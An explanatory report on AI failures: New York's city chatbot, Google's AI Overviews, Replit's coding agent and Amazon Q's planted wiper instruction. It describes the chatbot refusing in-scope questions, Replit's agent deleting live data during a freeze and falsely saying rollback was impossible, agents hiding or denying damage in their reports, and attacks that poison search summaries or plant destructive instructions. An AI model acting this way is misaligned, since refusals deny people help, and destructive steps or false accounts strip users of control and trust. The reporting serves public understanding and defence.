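By then the chatbot was refusing questions it should have answered. It told people who asked about rubbish collection, business licences and cash assistance that it only knew about New York City government topics, although all three are city government topics. The technology office had reviewed 48 questions that the chatbot should have answered and found that it had failed to answer 23, including one about who the mayor was.

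Small changes in wording could affect whether the chatbot helped. It gave a detailed answer about summer programmes for a "5 year old kid" but not for a "kid 5 year old". The auditors worried that this would disadvantage people with learning disabilities or those who speak English as a second language. When the auditors asked twice about putting out a restaurant's rubbish, the chatbot refused the first time and answered in detail the second.

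The auditors and the technology office disagreed about how to measure all this:

| Measure | Technology office | Auditors |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate answers | Over 95% | 84.8% to 92.7% in August 2025 |
| Negative feedback | About 2.25% of all responses | 71.4% of users who left a rating |

The auditors' accuracy figures differed from the office's because the auditors divided the number of accurate answers by all the questions users had asked, while the office divided by a smaller count of recorded prompts. The auditors' range still relied on the office's judgement of which answers were accurate. The auditors doubted the office's records, which listed no inconsistent answers for August.

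The two feedback figures seem to describe the same complaints. Users asked more than 2,200 questions in July and August 2025 and left 70 ratings, of which 50 were negative. Dividing the 50 negative ratings by all the questions counts everyone who left no rating as satisfied, while dividing them by the 70 ratings reflects only a small group who may have been unusually annoyed. Neither figure measures how many answers were wrong.

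Officials also told the auditors that they had no plans to move the chatbot out of beta testing. That weakens Adams's original defence, because the public would be testing the pilot indefinitely.

### The closure

Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, announced the end of the chatbot on 28 January 2026, within a month of taking office. He was speaking at a press conference about a $12 billion budget gap over two years, which the New York City Mayor's Office blamed on the previous administration in *Mayor Mamdani Details "Adams Budget Crisis"* (2026). When reporters asked what he might cut, Mamdani named the chatbot, which he called "functionally unusable". He said it was costing around half a million dollars and acknowledged that cutting it would not close the gap.

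His spokesperson, Dora Pekec, said that a member of his transition team had seen press reports about the chatbot and suggested closing it as a possible saving. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) noted that building the chatbot's foundations had reportedly cost nearly $600,000 and that its maintenance cost was unclear. Most of Mamdani's figure may therefore have been money already spent, in which case closing the chatbot saved less than he implied. MyCity as a whole had cost more than $100 million by October 2025.

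By 4 February, a notice had replaced the chatbot. It said that the "beta test has ended" and sent visitors to the city's main website, according to Wilkins in *Mamdani Shuts Down NYC's Disastrous AI Chatbot*.

Nobody knows how many people acted on the chatbot's wrong advice. Rigie had heard from business owners who were puzzled by its answers, but those owners had noticed that something was wrong. Neither The Markup's reporting nor the audit identifies an employer who took workers' tips because of the chatbot, or a tenant who lost a home. Such cases would be hard to trace, since a rejected tenant rarely learns what advice the landlord relied on. Fraser said his staff had searched for the wrong answers, so the city could at least have counted how many users received them. But the chatbot's page said the city would delete most data within 30 days.

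## Google's AI summaries of search results, 2024 to 2026

Google puts AI-written answers, which it calls AI Overviews, at the top of ordinary search results. People see them whether or not they want them, whereas New York's chatbot gave bad advice to people who had gone to a city website and asked a question. Google announced in May 2024 that it was bringing AI Overviews to everyone in the United States. Two years later they had over 2.5 billion users, according to Google's *I/O 2026* (2026).

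### How Google assembles a summary

Google's systems first determine whether a search should get a summary. The company says it shows one when AI adds something to the normal results and when it is confident in the answer, but it does not publish the exact criteria. A customised version of Gemini, Google's language model, then works with the search engine's ranking systems to find relevant pages. It writes an answer with links to pages that are supposed to support it.

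*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) compares Google's system to the retrieval-augmented generation behind many chatbots. A library or city can choose the documents its chatbot searches, but Google's system searches the open web, which includes satire, advertising and forum arguments.

Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 trending searches from a US location in March and April 2026. AI summaries appeared for 13.7% of all searches but for 64.7% of those phrased as questions. A typical summary cited eight pages. Nearly 30% of the websites cited did not appear on the first page of ordinary results for the same search.

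### Rocks, glue and planted facts

Soon after the launch, people began sharing absurd summaries on social media. One suggested eating rocks, and another recommended using glue to keep cheese on pizza.

Google's *AI Overviews*, a blog post from about two weeks after the announcement, explained what had happened. Practically nobody had ever searched for "How many rocks should I eat?", and hardly any web page discussed the question seriously. The system based its summary on a satirical article that a geological software company had republished on its website. The suggestion to use glue came from a discussion forum, where people often post sarcastic advice.

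According to the same post, the summaries generally don't make things up the way other AI products do, because Google built them "to only show information that is backed up by top web results". The post said errors usually occur because the system misinterprets the question or the language on a page, or finds little good material. Both examples fit this explanation, since the model repeated a joke as fact. Comparing the summary with its source would therefore not have caught the mistake.

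Google made more than a dozen technical changes. It improved its detection of nonsensical questions, limited the use of satire and humour in summaries, relied less on users' posts where they could mislead, and stopped showing summaries for some kinds of search. It also said that many of the circulating screenshots were fake, including some about smoking while pregnant and leaving dogs in cars. The viral examples are therefore a poor guide to how the product performed.

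Google said it had tested the feature extensively, but that no test compares with millions of people using it. Mayor Adams had defended New York's chatbot in much the same way. The defence is more convincing in Google's case, since few testers would have thought to ask how many rocks to eat, but Google could certainly have predicted that some forum posts would be jokes.

People can also deliberately exploit a shortage of good material. The Star's *How accurate are Google’s AI overviews?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, describes an experiment by the journalist Thomas Germain. He published a blog post about a fictional hot-dog-eating championship in South Dakota and ranked himself first. A day later, Google named him as the leading hot-dog eater among technology journalists and cited his victory. Unlike prompt injection, this required only a false statement on the page, not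 an instruction to the model.

Google's spokesperson Ned Adriance replied that most such examples involve searches nobody would really make. *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* (Dupré, 2026) reports that an Oregon man and an accomplice allegedly defrauded dozens of women of $1.3 million. According to the FBI, the man used manipulated AI Overviews to convince women that he was a professional American football player. This later case weakens Adriance's reply, because looking up a new acquaintance is a realistic search, and for most people's names there is little else online to contradict a planted story.

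### The Oumi test

Oumi, an AI start-up, ran the best-known test of the summaries' accuracy at the request of the New York Times. It ran 4,326 searches in October 2025, when Gemini 2 handled the most complex questions, and again in February 2026, after Google installed Gemini 3. The summaries answered 85% of the questions correctly in the first round and 91% in the second.

The questions came from SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions with known answers that OpenAI built to test language models. Oumi says its software ran each search and saved the summary along with the passages it linked to. An OpenAI model compared the summary with the known answer, and Oumi's own model, HallOumi++, then checked whether the linked passages supported each statement. People checked only a small sample of the models' judgements, which for HallOumi++ included 25 accurate summaries. Oumi sells tools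 for building models like HallOumi++, so the publicity was useful to it.

Google objected that SimpleQA contains wrong answers and "doesn't reflect what people are actually searching". It prefers its own corrected version, which has about a quarter of the questions. Oumi replied that Gemini models' scores on the two versions differ by no more than about three percentage points. That difference is small relative to a score of 91%, but it could equal a third of the remaining 9%.

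The objection about what people search for is stronger. SimpleQA's questions are deliberately hard, whereas many real searches are for a shop's opening hours or a film's cast, so the 9% may overstate how often an ordinary summary is wrong. But Oumi marked a summary correct if it answered the question correctly, even if it got something else wrong.

The test supports Google's claim that searching first helps. In Google's own analysis, Gemini 3 gave incorrect information 28% of the time, and the company said AI Overviews do better because they draw on search results.

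### Whether the cited pages support the answers

Accuracy rose between October and February, but so did the share of correct summaries containing something that the linked pages did not fully support, from 37% to 56%. Only 39% of all the February summaries were both correct and fully supported.

In one wrong answer, Google's summary gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home in Jamaica became a museum. It opened in May 1986. Of the three pages the summary linked to, a Facebook post by Marley's daughter did not mention the date, a travel blog was inexact, and Wikipedia gave both years. In another answer, Google linked to the Classical Music Hall of Fame's website, which lists the cellist Yo-Yo Ma, but said there was no record of his induction.

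Oumi used a strict standard, counting a whole summary as unsupported if it contained a single unsupported detail. Of the individual statements, 67% were supported. The true share may be higher, because Oumi checked only the passages that Google's links pointed to, and the missing facts may have been elsewhere on the page.

Xu and colleagues compared 98,020 statements from Google's AI summaries with the full text of the cited pages and found 11.0% unsupported. In 4.1% of cases the pages contradicted the statement or each other, and in the other 7.0% they did not mention it. Some of the missing support may have been in social media posts, which the researchers did not collect, but even on the most generous assumption, about 5.3% of statements would still be unsupported. The median summary contained 12 statements, so even a low rate of unsupported statements left only 41.9% of summaries fully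 supported.

Few users would catch an error in Google's AI summaries by checking the sources. Pew Research Center found that people clicked a link inside the summary in 1% of visits to pages that had a summary.

### How many wrong answers a year?

Google handles more than five trillion searches a year, and many news reports turned Oumi's error rate into an enormous number of wrong answers. The calculation has three factors:

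wrong summaries = searches × share of searches that show a summary × share of summaries that are wrong

The second factor is the share of searches that show a summary. Search Engine Roundtable's *Almost Half Of Google Searches Have AI Overviews & Climbing* (2026) gives two estimates from July 2026, about 43% from the web analytics company Similarweb and about 48% from its competitor Semrush. At the lower estimate, five trillion searches a year produce 2.15 trillion summaries. If 9% of those are wrong, Google shows 193.5 billion wrong summaries a year, or about 22 million an hour.

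The table keeps the 9% error rate and changes only the share:

| Share of searches with a summary | Where the share comes from | Wrong summaries a year | Wrong summaries an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.7% | Xu and colleagues, trending searches | 62 billion | 7 million |
| 43% | Similarweb | 194 billion | 22 million |
| 48% | Semrush | 216 billion | 25 million |
| 50% | A round assumption | 225 billion | 26 million |
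| 100% | Every search counted | 450 billion | 51 million |

In *Google's AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day*, Chandler (2026) explicitly used the 50% assumption. TechSpot reported more than 57 million wrong answers an hour, which is the hourly equivalent of a tenth of all five trillion annual searches. That is about two and a half times the result with Similarweb's share. Search Engine Land also started from all searches. The Times apparently did too, but its vague figure of "tens of millions" an hour would still be true at 43%.

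The correct share for February 2026, when Oumi measured the 9%, is uncertain. Search Engine Roundtable's figures from a year before the July estimates were 13% to 20%, so the share was rising quickly. Xu and colleagues' result is low partly because half of their trending searches were about sport, and most were not questions.

The error rate is even less certain. If ordinary searches produced wrong summaries only 3% of the time, the total based on Similarweb's share would fall to about 65 billion a year. Millions of wrong summaries an hour is a reasonable estimate, but the data don't support a much more precise figure.

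Some wrong summaries don't mislead anyone. In late 2025 Stephen Punwasi, a data analyst in Toronto, asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died. According to the summary, there were no credible reports of Hogan's death, but Punwasi had just seen a news story about it, and a headline below the summary confirmed it. Nobody has counted how many people believe the wrong summaries they see.

### The Guardian's health investigation

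In January 2026 the Guardian reported that health charities and medical experts had found misleading advice in AI Overviews. According to a summary in Search Engine Journal, a trade publication, one Overview advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. Anna Jewell of Pancreatic Cancer UK called the advice "completely incorrect" and said following it could leave patients too unwell for treatment. Another Overview listed the pap test as a test for vaginal cancer, which the head of the Eve Appeal, a cancer charity, said was completely wrong. Stephen Buckley of the mental health charity Mind said some summaries about psychosis and eating disorders could discourage people from seeking help.

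Google replied that many of the examples were incomplete screenshots, and that as far as it could tell the summaries linked to reputable sources and recommended expert advice. It also said that AI Overviews were about as accurate as featured snippets, the short extracts Google displays from web pages. However, *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,508 real searches about baby care and pregnancy, and found that the two features were inconsistent with each other in 33% of cases where both appeared on the same page.

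Google later removed the summaries for two searches about normal results, one for liver blood tests and one for liver function tests. Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026) confirmed that neither search still produced a summary. The summaries had reportedly listed many numbers without accounting for a patient's age, sex, ethnicity or nationality. Experts worried that people with liver disease might wrongly think their results were normal and delay follow-up care.

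Google told Gizmodo that its clinicians had reviewed the examples and found that in many instances the information "was not inaccurate" and had support from high-quality websites. Both sides could be right about the liver tests, because a range can match the cited page and still mislead a patient to whom it doesn't apply.

Android Authority pointed out that the removal covered only specific phrases, not health searches in general. Google had said in 2024 that it doesn't simply fix queries one by one, but the visible remedy in this case was close to that.

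The Guardian chose its examples, so they do not show how often health summaries are wrong. Xu and colleagues found that the cited pages supported 94.8% of statements in health summaries, the highest share of any category, but they examined only 74 such summaries.

Google's general safeguard is a line below each Overview telling people that AI makes mistakes and that they should double-check. Gregory's follow-up, *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, criticised the company for not making such warnings prominent enough on medical answers. As with New York's chatbot, a warning also leaves users to work out which answers are wrong. A German court held Google liable for false answers in AI Overviews. Bonk (2026) reported the ruling in *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers* in June, a month after the Hamm court ruled on the cosmetic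 clinic's chatbot.

### Tests since the changes of May 2026

In May 2026 Google made Gemini 3.5 Flash the default model in AI Mode, the conversational version of its search. It also combined AI Mode and AI Overviews into what it called one seamless experience (*100 things we announced at I/O 2026*, 2026).

Two months later Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, rated both features an "Unacceptable Risk" for children. Its researchers had run more than 2,600 searches on child accounts with Google's SafeSearch filter on. The problems they found included inaccurate information, instructions for deepfakes and poor handling of mental health crises, according to *Google Search AI is under fire after safety report slams its safeguards* (Bonggolto, 2026). Google disputed the report.

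In the newest large test of accuracy, run from 16 to 18 September 2026, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues put 3,611 health questions to Google and got a summary for 96.4% of them (*Does the Citation Matter?*, 2026). The questions came from HealthBench, an OpenAI test in which doctors wrote criteria for a good answer to each question. An OpenAI model did the grading. In an earlier comparison, it had agreed with doctors slightly more often than the doctors agreed with each other.

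The summaries earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness. About 89% of the lost accuracy points were for leaving something out rather than saying something false. Where the doctors had included a general check for factual errors, 93.4% of summaries passed it. The summaries also referred people to care with appropriate urgency in 94.9% of emergency cases.

The summaries did worse on a more specific check. For 2,065 of the questions, doctors had named a particular inaccurate or harmful claim that an answer should avoid, such as advice to check a patient's blood every two weeks when a drug could become toxic within days. Of the summaries for these questions, 22.2% made at least one such claim.

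These results can't show whether the summaries have improved since Oumi's test, because the questions and grading were different. The HealthBench questions averaged about 44 words, far longer than most searches, and doctors wrote the grading criteria for longer answers. But Agnoli and colleagues repeated the analysis with only the shorter questions and reached the same main conclusions.

They also estimated that the cited pages supported only 56.7% of the statements that had citations, with a range of 45% to 69%. In one example, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The summary said to keep the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended. Some summaries had no citations, more often for high-risk questions (17.6%) than for low-risk ones (6.4%).

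Better-supported summaries were no more accurate than the others, and those without citations scored about as well as those with them. This seems inconsistent with Google's account that the summaries are built on top web results. Agnoli and colleagues suggest that Gemini may rely more on what it learned in training than on the pages it finds, or may write the answer first and look for matching citations afterwards. Alternatively, the pages themselves may be out of date or not reflect medical consensus. To find out, researchers would have to compare Gemini's answers to the same questions with and without search.

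## Replit's coding agent and the deleted database, July 2025

In July 2025 a coding agent on Replit, an online platform for building software, deleted the live data of an app it was helping to build, even though its user had told it not to change anything. Nobody had attacked the agent. It did the harm directly, whereas wrong answers from chatbots and search summaries do harm only when somebody relies on them.

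The user was Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, which runs a community and events for software founders. He was trying "vibe coding", in which a person describes software in ordinary language and an AI writes it. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) follows his posts day by day. He built a prototype in a few hours, and on 17 July he called Replit the most addictive app he had ever used, although he had already spent more than $600 on top of his $25 monthly plan. The next day he complained that the agent kept covering up bugs with fake data and reports.

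A standing rule in the project's files required the agent to get explicit permission before making any changes and to show every proposed change first. Lemkin had also declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may alter the software. On the ninth day he found the data was gone. When he asked, the agent confirmed that it had wiped the records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*.

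At the time, Replit used a single database for previewing an app, testing it and running it live, so an agent working on a draft could destroy real data. SaaStr had never imagined that these would be the same database, according to its article *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*.

SaaStr's account also says that the agent ignored eleven warnings in capital letters during the freeze, and many retellings repeat this. But The Register quotes Lemkin's remark about the eleven warnings next to a complaint that the agent had filled a database with 4,000 fictional people, so the warnings may have been about invented data. Either way, the rule against changes appears in the screenshots Lemkin posted.

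### The agent's false account of the damage

The agent told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback, which restores an earlier saved state, was impossible. But Lemkin found that the rollback worked. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on recoverable data.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs", TechTarget reported. Cursor's support bot failed in a similar way, giving a confident answer without the relevant information.

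The agent's account of the deletion is also unreliable. It included the claim that the agent had "destroyed months of work in seconds", but Lemkin had been using Replit for nine days. Many reports repeated the agent's explanation that it ran a database command because it "panicked" when the database appeared empty. But a language model asked to explain its behavior generates a plausible explanation, not a record of what happened inside it. The published reports also don't explain why the database apparently looked empty before the agent ran the command.

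Masad's own statement is better evidence. According to Fortune (2025), he wrote that the agent "deleted data from the production database" and that this was unacceptable. His statement confirms the deletion but not the reason for it.

The damage was smaller than headlines about a company losing its database suggested. Lemkin said the data was real but the app was a demo, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*. He put his loss at around 100 hours of work. SaaStr gives about the same figure for the total time spent building the app, so it is unclear how much of that work the recovery saved. Kumar and colleagues class the incident as real data loss, in contrast to the EchoLeak demonstration.

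### What Replit changed

Masad announced several fixes within days. Replit would automatically separate each app's development database from its live one, improve its backups and rollbacks, and give the agent access to the company's documentation. It would also add a mode in which users could plan with the agent without risk to their code. Heise online reported that Replit had promised Lemkin compensation.

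Lemkin welcomed the changes but doubted they would enforce a freeze. On 20 July he wrote that there was no way to enforce one in apps like Replit, and seconds later the agent broke the freeze again. The planning mode lets a user talk to the agent safely, but the agent can make changes once the user leaves that mode.

A freeze written into an agent's instructions is only more text for the model and can't block an action. Blocking one requires a safeguard that works whether or not the model follows its instructions, such as separate databases.

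Replit's current documentation, *Production Databases*, says that the agent cannot modify the live database directly and can read it only through a read-only copy. The agent can still change the live database indirectly, because it can restructure the development database, and Replit applies those structural changes to the live database when the user publishes the app. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for the user's approval. This protection depends partly on the user's attention, because a user who fails to confirm that a column was only renamed will lose its contents.

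Replit also took time to extend the separation to every app. Under its older system, a copied app remained connected to the original's database, and Replit did not shut down these shared databases until June 2026.

### Rebuilding the incident

News reports usually establish what an agent did but not why. The Replit deletion could have come from a careless model, excessive access or a misunderstood task, and each would need a different fix. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) at Texas A&M University tried to separate such explanations by experiment, using a system they call ROGUE-AI.

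For each incident, ROGUE-AI builds two offline versions of the situation. One contains the hazard reported as the cause. The other, the matched control, is meant to be identical except that it lacks the hazard. An AI agent does the same task several times in each version, and an ordinary program checks the final state of the files or database to determine whether harm occurred.

In the Replit version, the agent works under a code freeze, and a user reports that a demo app's search for executives is broken. According to the app's documentation, preview, testing and live use share a database. The app's automated tests first recreate the table of executives in that database, so an agent that runs them to check its repair wipes 1,206 live records. In the control version, the tests use a temporary database, and running them does no damage.

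The measure is the difference between two harm rates:

effect of the hazard = harm rate with the hazard − harm rate without it

About half of the Replit sessions with the shared database lost the records, compared with none of the 15 control sessions.

The lack of deletions in the control is unsurprising, since the normal way of doing the task cannot reach the live data there. The control still matters, because deletions there would have pointed to a cause other than the shared tests.

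The 50% figure combines results from five models that behaved very differently: DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna and GPT-5.6-sol. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost data in one of three sessions, GPT-5.6-sol in none of three, and GPT-5.6-luna in none of six, so most of the losses must have come from the Gemini and DeepSeek models. GPT-5.6-luna also lost no data in 60 further sessions, although by the statistical method Wang and colleagues use, that result is still compatible with a true harm rate of up to about 6%.

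Wang and colleagues also ran the test in two commercial coding agents, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code. Neither lost data in three sessions, and both asked for permission because of the freeze. Such a deletion is therefore still possible with some models, but far from inevitable.

The rebuild tests whether a shared database is dangerous, but it may not repeat what Replit's agent did. According to Lemkin's screenshots, the agent ran a database command directly, whereas in the rebuild the damage comes from running tests. This choice has some basis, since Lemkin later found that Replit couldn't guarantee that a test would run without deleting a database. Lemkin was also apparently using Claude Sonnet 4, which was not among the five models in the rebuild.

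### Results across 108 replications

Wang and colleagues collected 253 reports of agent incidents from January 2025 to October 2026 and built 108 replications of 96 of them. These include one in which an OpenAI agent entered Australian government health portals. The reported harm occurred at least once in 89% of the replications.

The 89% includes failures that the five models did not reproduce. In the main runs, at least one of those models caused harm in 57 replications, or 53%. The researchers investigated the other 51 and got 39 more to produce the harm. In 23 of these, they only had to substitute older or weaker models, so those reports probably describe mistakes that the five newer models no longer make. The other 16 succeeded after further work on the replication, such as giving the agent more turns or restoring a product detail that the report had left out. The control received the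 same changes.

A replication counted as a success if at least one session was harmful. On a stricter test, 32 replications showed a statistically significant difference between the hazard and control sessions.

The harm rate per session better shows how often an agent makes these mistakes. In sessions with a hazard, it ranged from 18% for GPT-5.6-luna to 33% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, compared with at most 1% in control sessions without one. GPT-5.6-luna caused harm in 64 of 357 sessions with a hazard (17.9%) and 1 of 549 without (0.2%), an effect of 17.7 percentage points.

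These rates come from situations chosen because an agent had already failed in them, so they are weak evidence of how often agents fail in everyday work. On 63 of the replications, harm occurred in 12% of sessions with a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, compared with 15% to 35% for the five older models.

The situation usually mattered far more than the model. Differences between replications accounted for 75% of the variation in harm rates, while differences between models accounted for only 2%. All five models failed in 18 replications, and none failed in 51. In the other 39, including the Replit case, some models failed and others did not.

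At least four of the five models repeated a failure of Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks. Apple's iCloud service can keep a file's contents online and leave an empty placeholder on the computer. An agent asked to reorganise a folder copied the placeholders and then deleted the originals. Codex CLI and Claude Code had both stopped for user input in the Replit test, but they destroyed the files in every session of this test. The copy passes the user's own check because a copied placeholder matches the original exactly.

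### Harm without an attacker

Of the 72 incidents in the study's catalogue that caused harm in real use, 62 had no attacker and only two were prompt injections. The most common harm was data loss, in 32 cases. In one, an assistant had been instructed only to suggest which emails to delete. That instruction was lost when the software condensed the long conversation to save space, and the assistant deleted more than 200 emails.

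Of 89 demonstrations by researchers on real products, 88 involved an attacker and 76 were prompt injections. A developer who reads mostly security research could easily prepare for the wrong problem, because a defence that looks for planted instructions will find none when an agent wipes a database by running its tests. In the registry that Kumar and colleagues compiled, 87 of the 92 safety failures without an attacker had real consequences.

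But 62 of 72 can't be read as the share of AI-related harm that happens by accident, because the study excludes incidents in which a malicious owner used an agent as intended and counts ten attack campaigns separately. Accidents are probably also overrepresented, since a person whose files have vanished knows it and may post about it, while the victim of a quiet data theft may never find out.

Attacks still caused harm in the replications, but the amount depended on the type of attack. Prompt injections did less harm than incidents without an attacker for all five models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused no harm in 138 sessions with untrusted instructions, but caused harm in 26% of sessions without an attacker. Malicious add-ons were the most dangerous category, causing harm in 49% to 73% of sessions, depending on the model. In these cases, the user asks the agent to install or use a tool, and the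 agent follows the tool's directions.

### Warnings that name the hazard

In most harmful sessions, the agent was doing what its task required and apparently did not recognise the danger. Wang and colleagues had another model read 164 harmful sessions of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. In 64 of them, the agent had already read something that revealed the hazard, but it never mentioned the hazard in its own text before the harmful step.

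The researchers therefore tested whether a warning would help. They gave each model the 7 to 11 replications in which it had failed most consistently, and added a warning after every tool result. In the Replit case, the warning said that the tests delete the live database. Since any extra text might change an agent's behavior, they also tried a neutral note of the same length that didn't mention the hazard.

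| Change to the situation | Sessions with harm, lowest to highest of the five models |
|---|---|
| None | 85% to 98% |
| Neutral note of the same length | 83% to 98% |
| Note stating the hazard only | 58% to 82% |
| Note stating the hazard and its consequence | 2.5% to 62% |
| Rule repeated in the user's message | 67% to 80% |
| Safe method available but not mentioned in the task | 67% to 100% |
| Safe method named in the task | 17% to 60% |

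The full warning reduced harm for every model, and the neutral note made almost no difference, so the warning's content must have caused the reduction. The reduction was largest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which caused harm in one of 40 sessions with the warning. Repeating a rule helped much less, which fits Lemkin's experience of repeatedly giving the same order.

A warning is not enough to stop some models. Replays of the harmful step, with one change at a time, showed that DeepSeek-V4-Flash had detected the hazard and acted anyway in 22 of 49 harmful sessions, and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 15 of 49.

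An operator also can't warn an agent about a hazard it doesn't know exists, and SaaStr didn't know that its databases were shared. Replit did know, and it could remove the danger by separating them, which is safer than warning the agent. Wang and colleagues likewise recommend keeping the credentials for live systems out of an agent's reach. Warnings make more sense for hazards that an operator can't remove, such as the iCloud placeholders.

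Another option is to require a person's approval for each risky action. None of the five models caused harm when a simulated user decided what to approve, but GPT-5.6-luna then finished only 7 of 27 tasks. The simulated user approved only what the task called for, and real people may be less careful.

### How closely a rebuild can match the original

Wang and colleagues had no access to the companies' logs. Public reports seldom give the exact model, its standing instructions or the conversation before the failure, so the researchers filled the gaps with neutral defaults. This is a serious limitation in the Replit case because Lemkin had worked with the agent for about 100 hours before the deletion, whereas the test agents had at most 26 turns. If the long conversation contributed to the failure, the rebuild would not reproduce that effect.

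Missing context may also explain some of the 12 replications that never produced harm. Seven involved destructive actions or cloud systems, and their reports describe the harmful command but little of what led to it. EchoLeak was another of the 12. Failing to reproduce an incident therefore doesn't show that the report was false.

AI systems also did most of the work of finding reports, building the tests and reviewing them, and they can make the same kinds of mistakes as the agents under test. A model from a different company reviewed each build. In a trial, this review and the automatic checks rejected all 8 faulty builds, but also 11 of 18 sound ones. Some faults still got through. In seven of the replications that produced harm, the hazard was not the only difference between the control and the incident.

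The program that checks for harm does not use the agent's account of its own work. This is sensible because Gemini 3.5 Flash's final message omitted or denied the damage in 77 of 136 harmful sessions.

To find out how much the results depend on who builds the test, the researchers had a second AI system rebuild the tests for 11 incidents without seeing the first versions. Harm occurred at almost the same overall rate, in 11 of 30 sessions with the new versions and 11 of 33 with the originals. But for 5 of the 11 incidents, the incident recurred in one version and not the other. The study's averages are therefore more reliable than its result for any one incident, including Replit's.

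## Amazon's coding assistant and the planted instruction, July 2025

In the same week that Replit's agent deleted Lemkin's data, Amazon released a version of its coding assistant in which an outsider had hidden an instruction to delete the user's files and cloud resources. The instruction failed because of an error in the intruder's code, and nobody has publicly identified a customer who lost anything.

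The assistant, Amazon Q Developer, helps programmers write code and can run commands on their computers. An extension adds it to Visual Studio Code, a popular code editor. SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025) put the number of installations at more than 964,000. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division, keeps the extension's code in a public repository on GitHub, where anyone can read it and propose changes.

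### An access token with too much authority

AWS tested proposed changes with its own build service, CodeBuild, which needs an access token to work with a repository. AWS (2025) explained in a security notice that an outsider could propose a change containing code that extracted this token when CodeBuild ran it. The build could start automatically, before anyone had reviewed the change.

The stolen token let its holder change the code directly as well as read it. The theft of a read-only token would hardly have mattered, since the code was already public. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) calls the stolen token "inappropriately scoped", meaning that it gave more access than it should have.

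Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences reported the weakness in CodeBuild to AWS. While investigating, AWS found that someone had already used it to steal the token for two repositories, including the extension's.

The intruder did not need AI to get in, whereas the attacker who took over the release system of another coding assistant, Cline, in February 2026 did so through an AI assistant that read public text. Matt Moore of the security company Chainguard told The Stack that AI "wasn't the problem. It was the bait." That fairly describes the Amazon break-in, but AI made the rest of the attack simpler. Amazon's assistant could already delete files and use a developer's cloud account, so the intruder could write a request in English instead of a destructive program.

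It is unclear when the intruder got the token. The intruder claimed to have proposed a change in late June from an account with no special access, and to have received "admin credentials on a silver platter". Zenity Labs' *Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection* found no activity by the intruder's known account in that repository in June, but the intruder may have used another account or erased the evidence. The Stack reported that AWS appeared to be deleting public traces of the incident.

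### From the first change to the withdrawal

Zenity Labs, the research arm of a company that sells security for AI agents, reconstructed most of this timeline from public GitHub records. The last two rows come from the dates on AWS's notice, converted from Pacific time.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 July, 07:52 | The intruder's account posts a complaint calling Amazon Q deceptive |
| 13 July, 20:10 | The same account adds the instruction to the repository |
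| 13 July, 20:30 | It alters the packaging script so that the public release will contain the instruction |
| 17 July, 20:29 | Amazon releases version 1.84.0 |
| 18 July, 23:21 | Developers reverse the change to the packaging script |
| 19 July, 03:58 | Amazon releases a clean version, 1.85.0 |
| 23 July, 14:02 | 404 Media reports the incident |
| 24 July, 01:00 | AWS publishes its first notice |
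| 26 July, 01:00 | AWS publishes a revised notice |

The altered script added the instruction only to release builds, so tests of the extension would not have revealed it. Amazon's release process then included it automatically. Michael Bargury, Zenity's co-founder, considered the intruder sophisticated, partly because they disguised the changes as a colleague's routine work and added them on a Sunday.

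Version 1.84.0 was the newest release for about 31 hours. Three people reviewed the reversal on 18 July, which Zenity Labs found was unusual for this repository. Amazon's developers had therefore probably realised by then that something was wrong. AWS told customers nothing for almost five more days, until about 11 hours after the press report. The Information's *AWS Took its Time Disclosing Security Flaw in AI Coding Tool* pointed out that an earlier notice would have let customers check their computers immediately.

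### Amazon's two notices

In its first notice, preserved on thenote.app, AWS said that somebody had "attempted" a "potentially unapproved code modification" and that the issue had not affected "any production services or end-users". A customer could reasonably have concluded from this that the code never left the repository. A spokesperson called the move to version 1.85 "an added precaution", according to AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q*.

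In its revised notice of 25 July, AWS said that it had distributed the malicious code with the extension and that the code had failed because of a syntax error. Updating had previously been a precaution, but AWS now told customers to stop using every copy of version 1.84.0 because it still contained the code.

Even in the revised notice, AWS wrote imprecisely that the code "was unsuccessful in executing". According to the official vulnerability record, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-8217* (2025), the code did run when a user started the extension, but the error stopped it from calling the assistant. The security company Wiz also concluded that the code ran on users' machines.

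### Was no customer affected?

AWS said it had confirmed that the incident affected no customer resources. Corey Quinn, who writes the newsletter Last Week in AWS, argued that the company couldn't know this. The instruction told the assistant to record its deletions in a file on the user's computer, which Amazon had no way to inspect.

Quinn wrote this before AWS mentioned the syntax error. If the error broke the call to the assistant on every computer, AWS could confirm that from the code alone. The claim that nobody lost data is therefore fairly well supported, although it covers only the code that investigators found. Bargury asked AWS what else the stolen token could reach and how long its repositories had been exposed, and The Stack listed both questions as unanswered.

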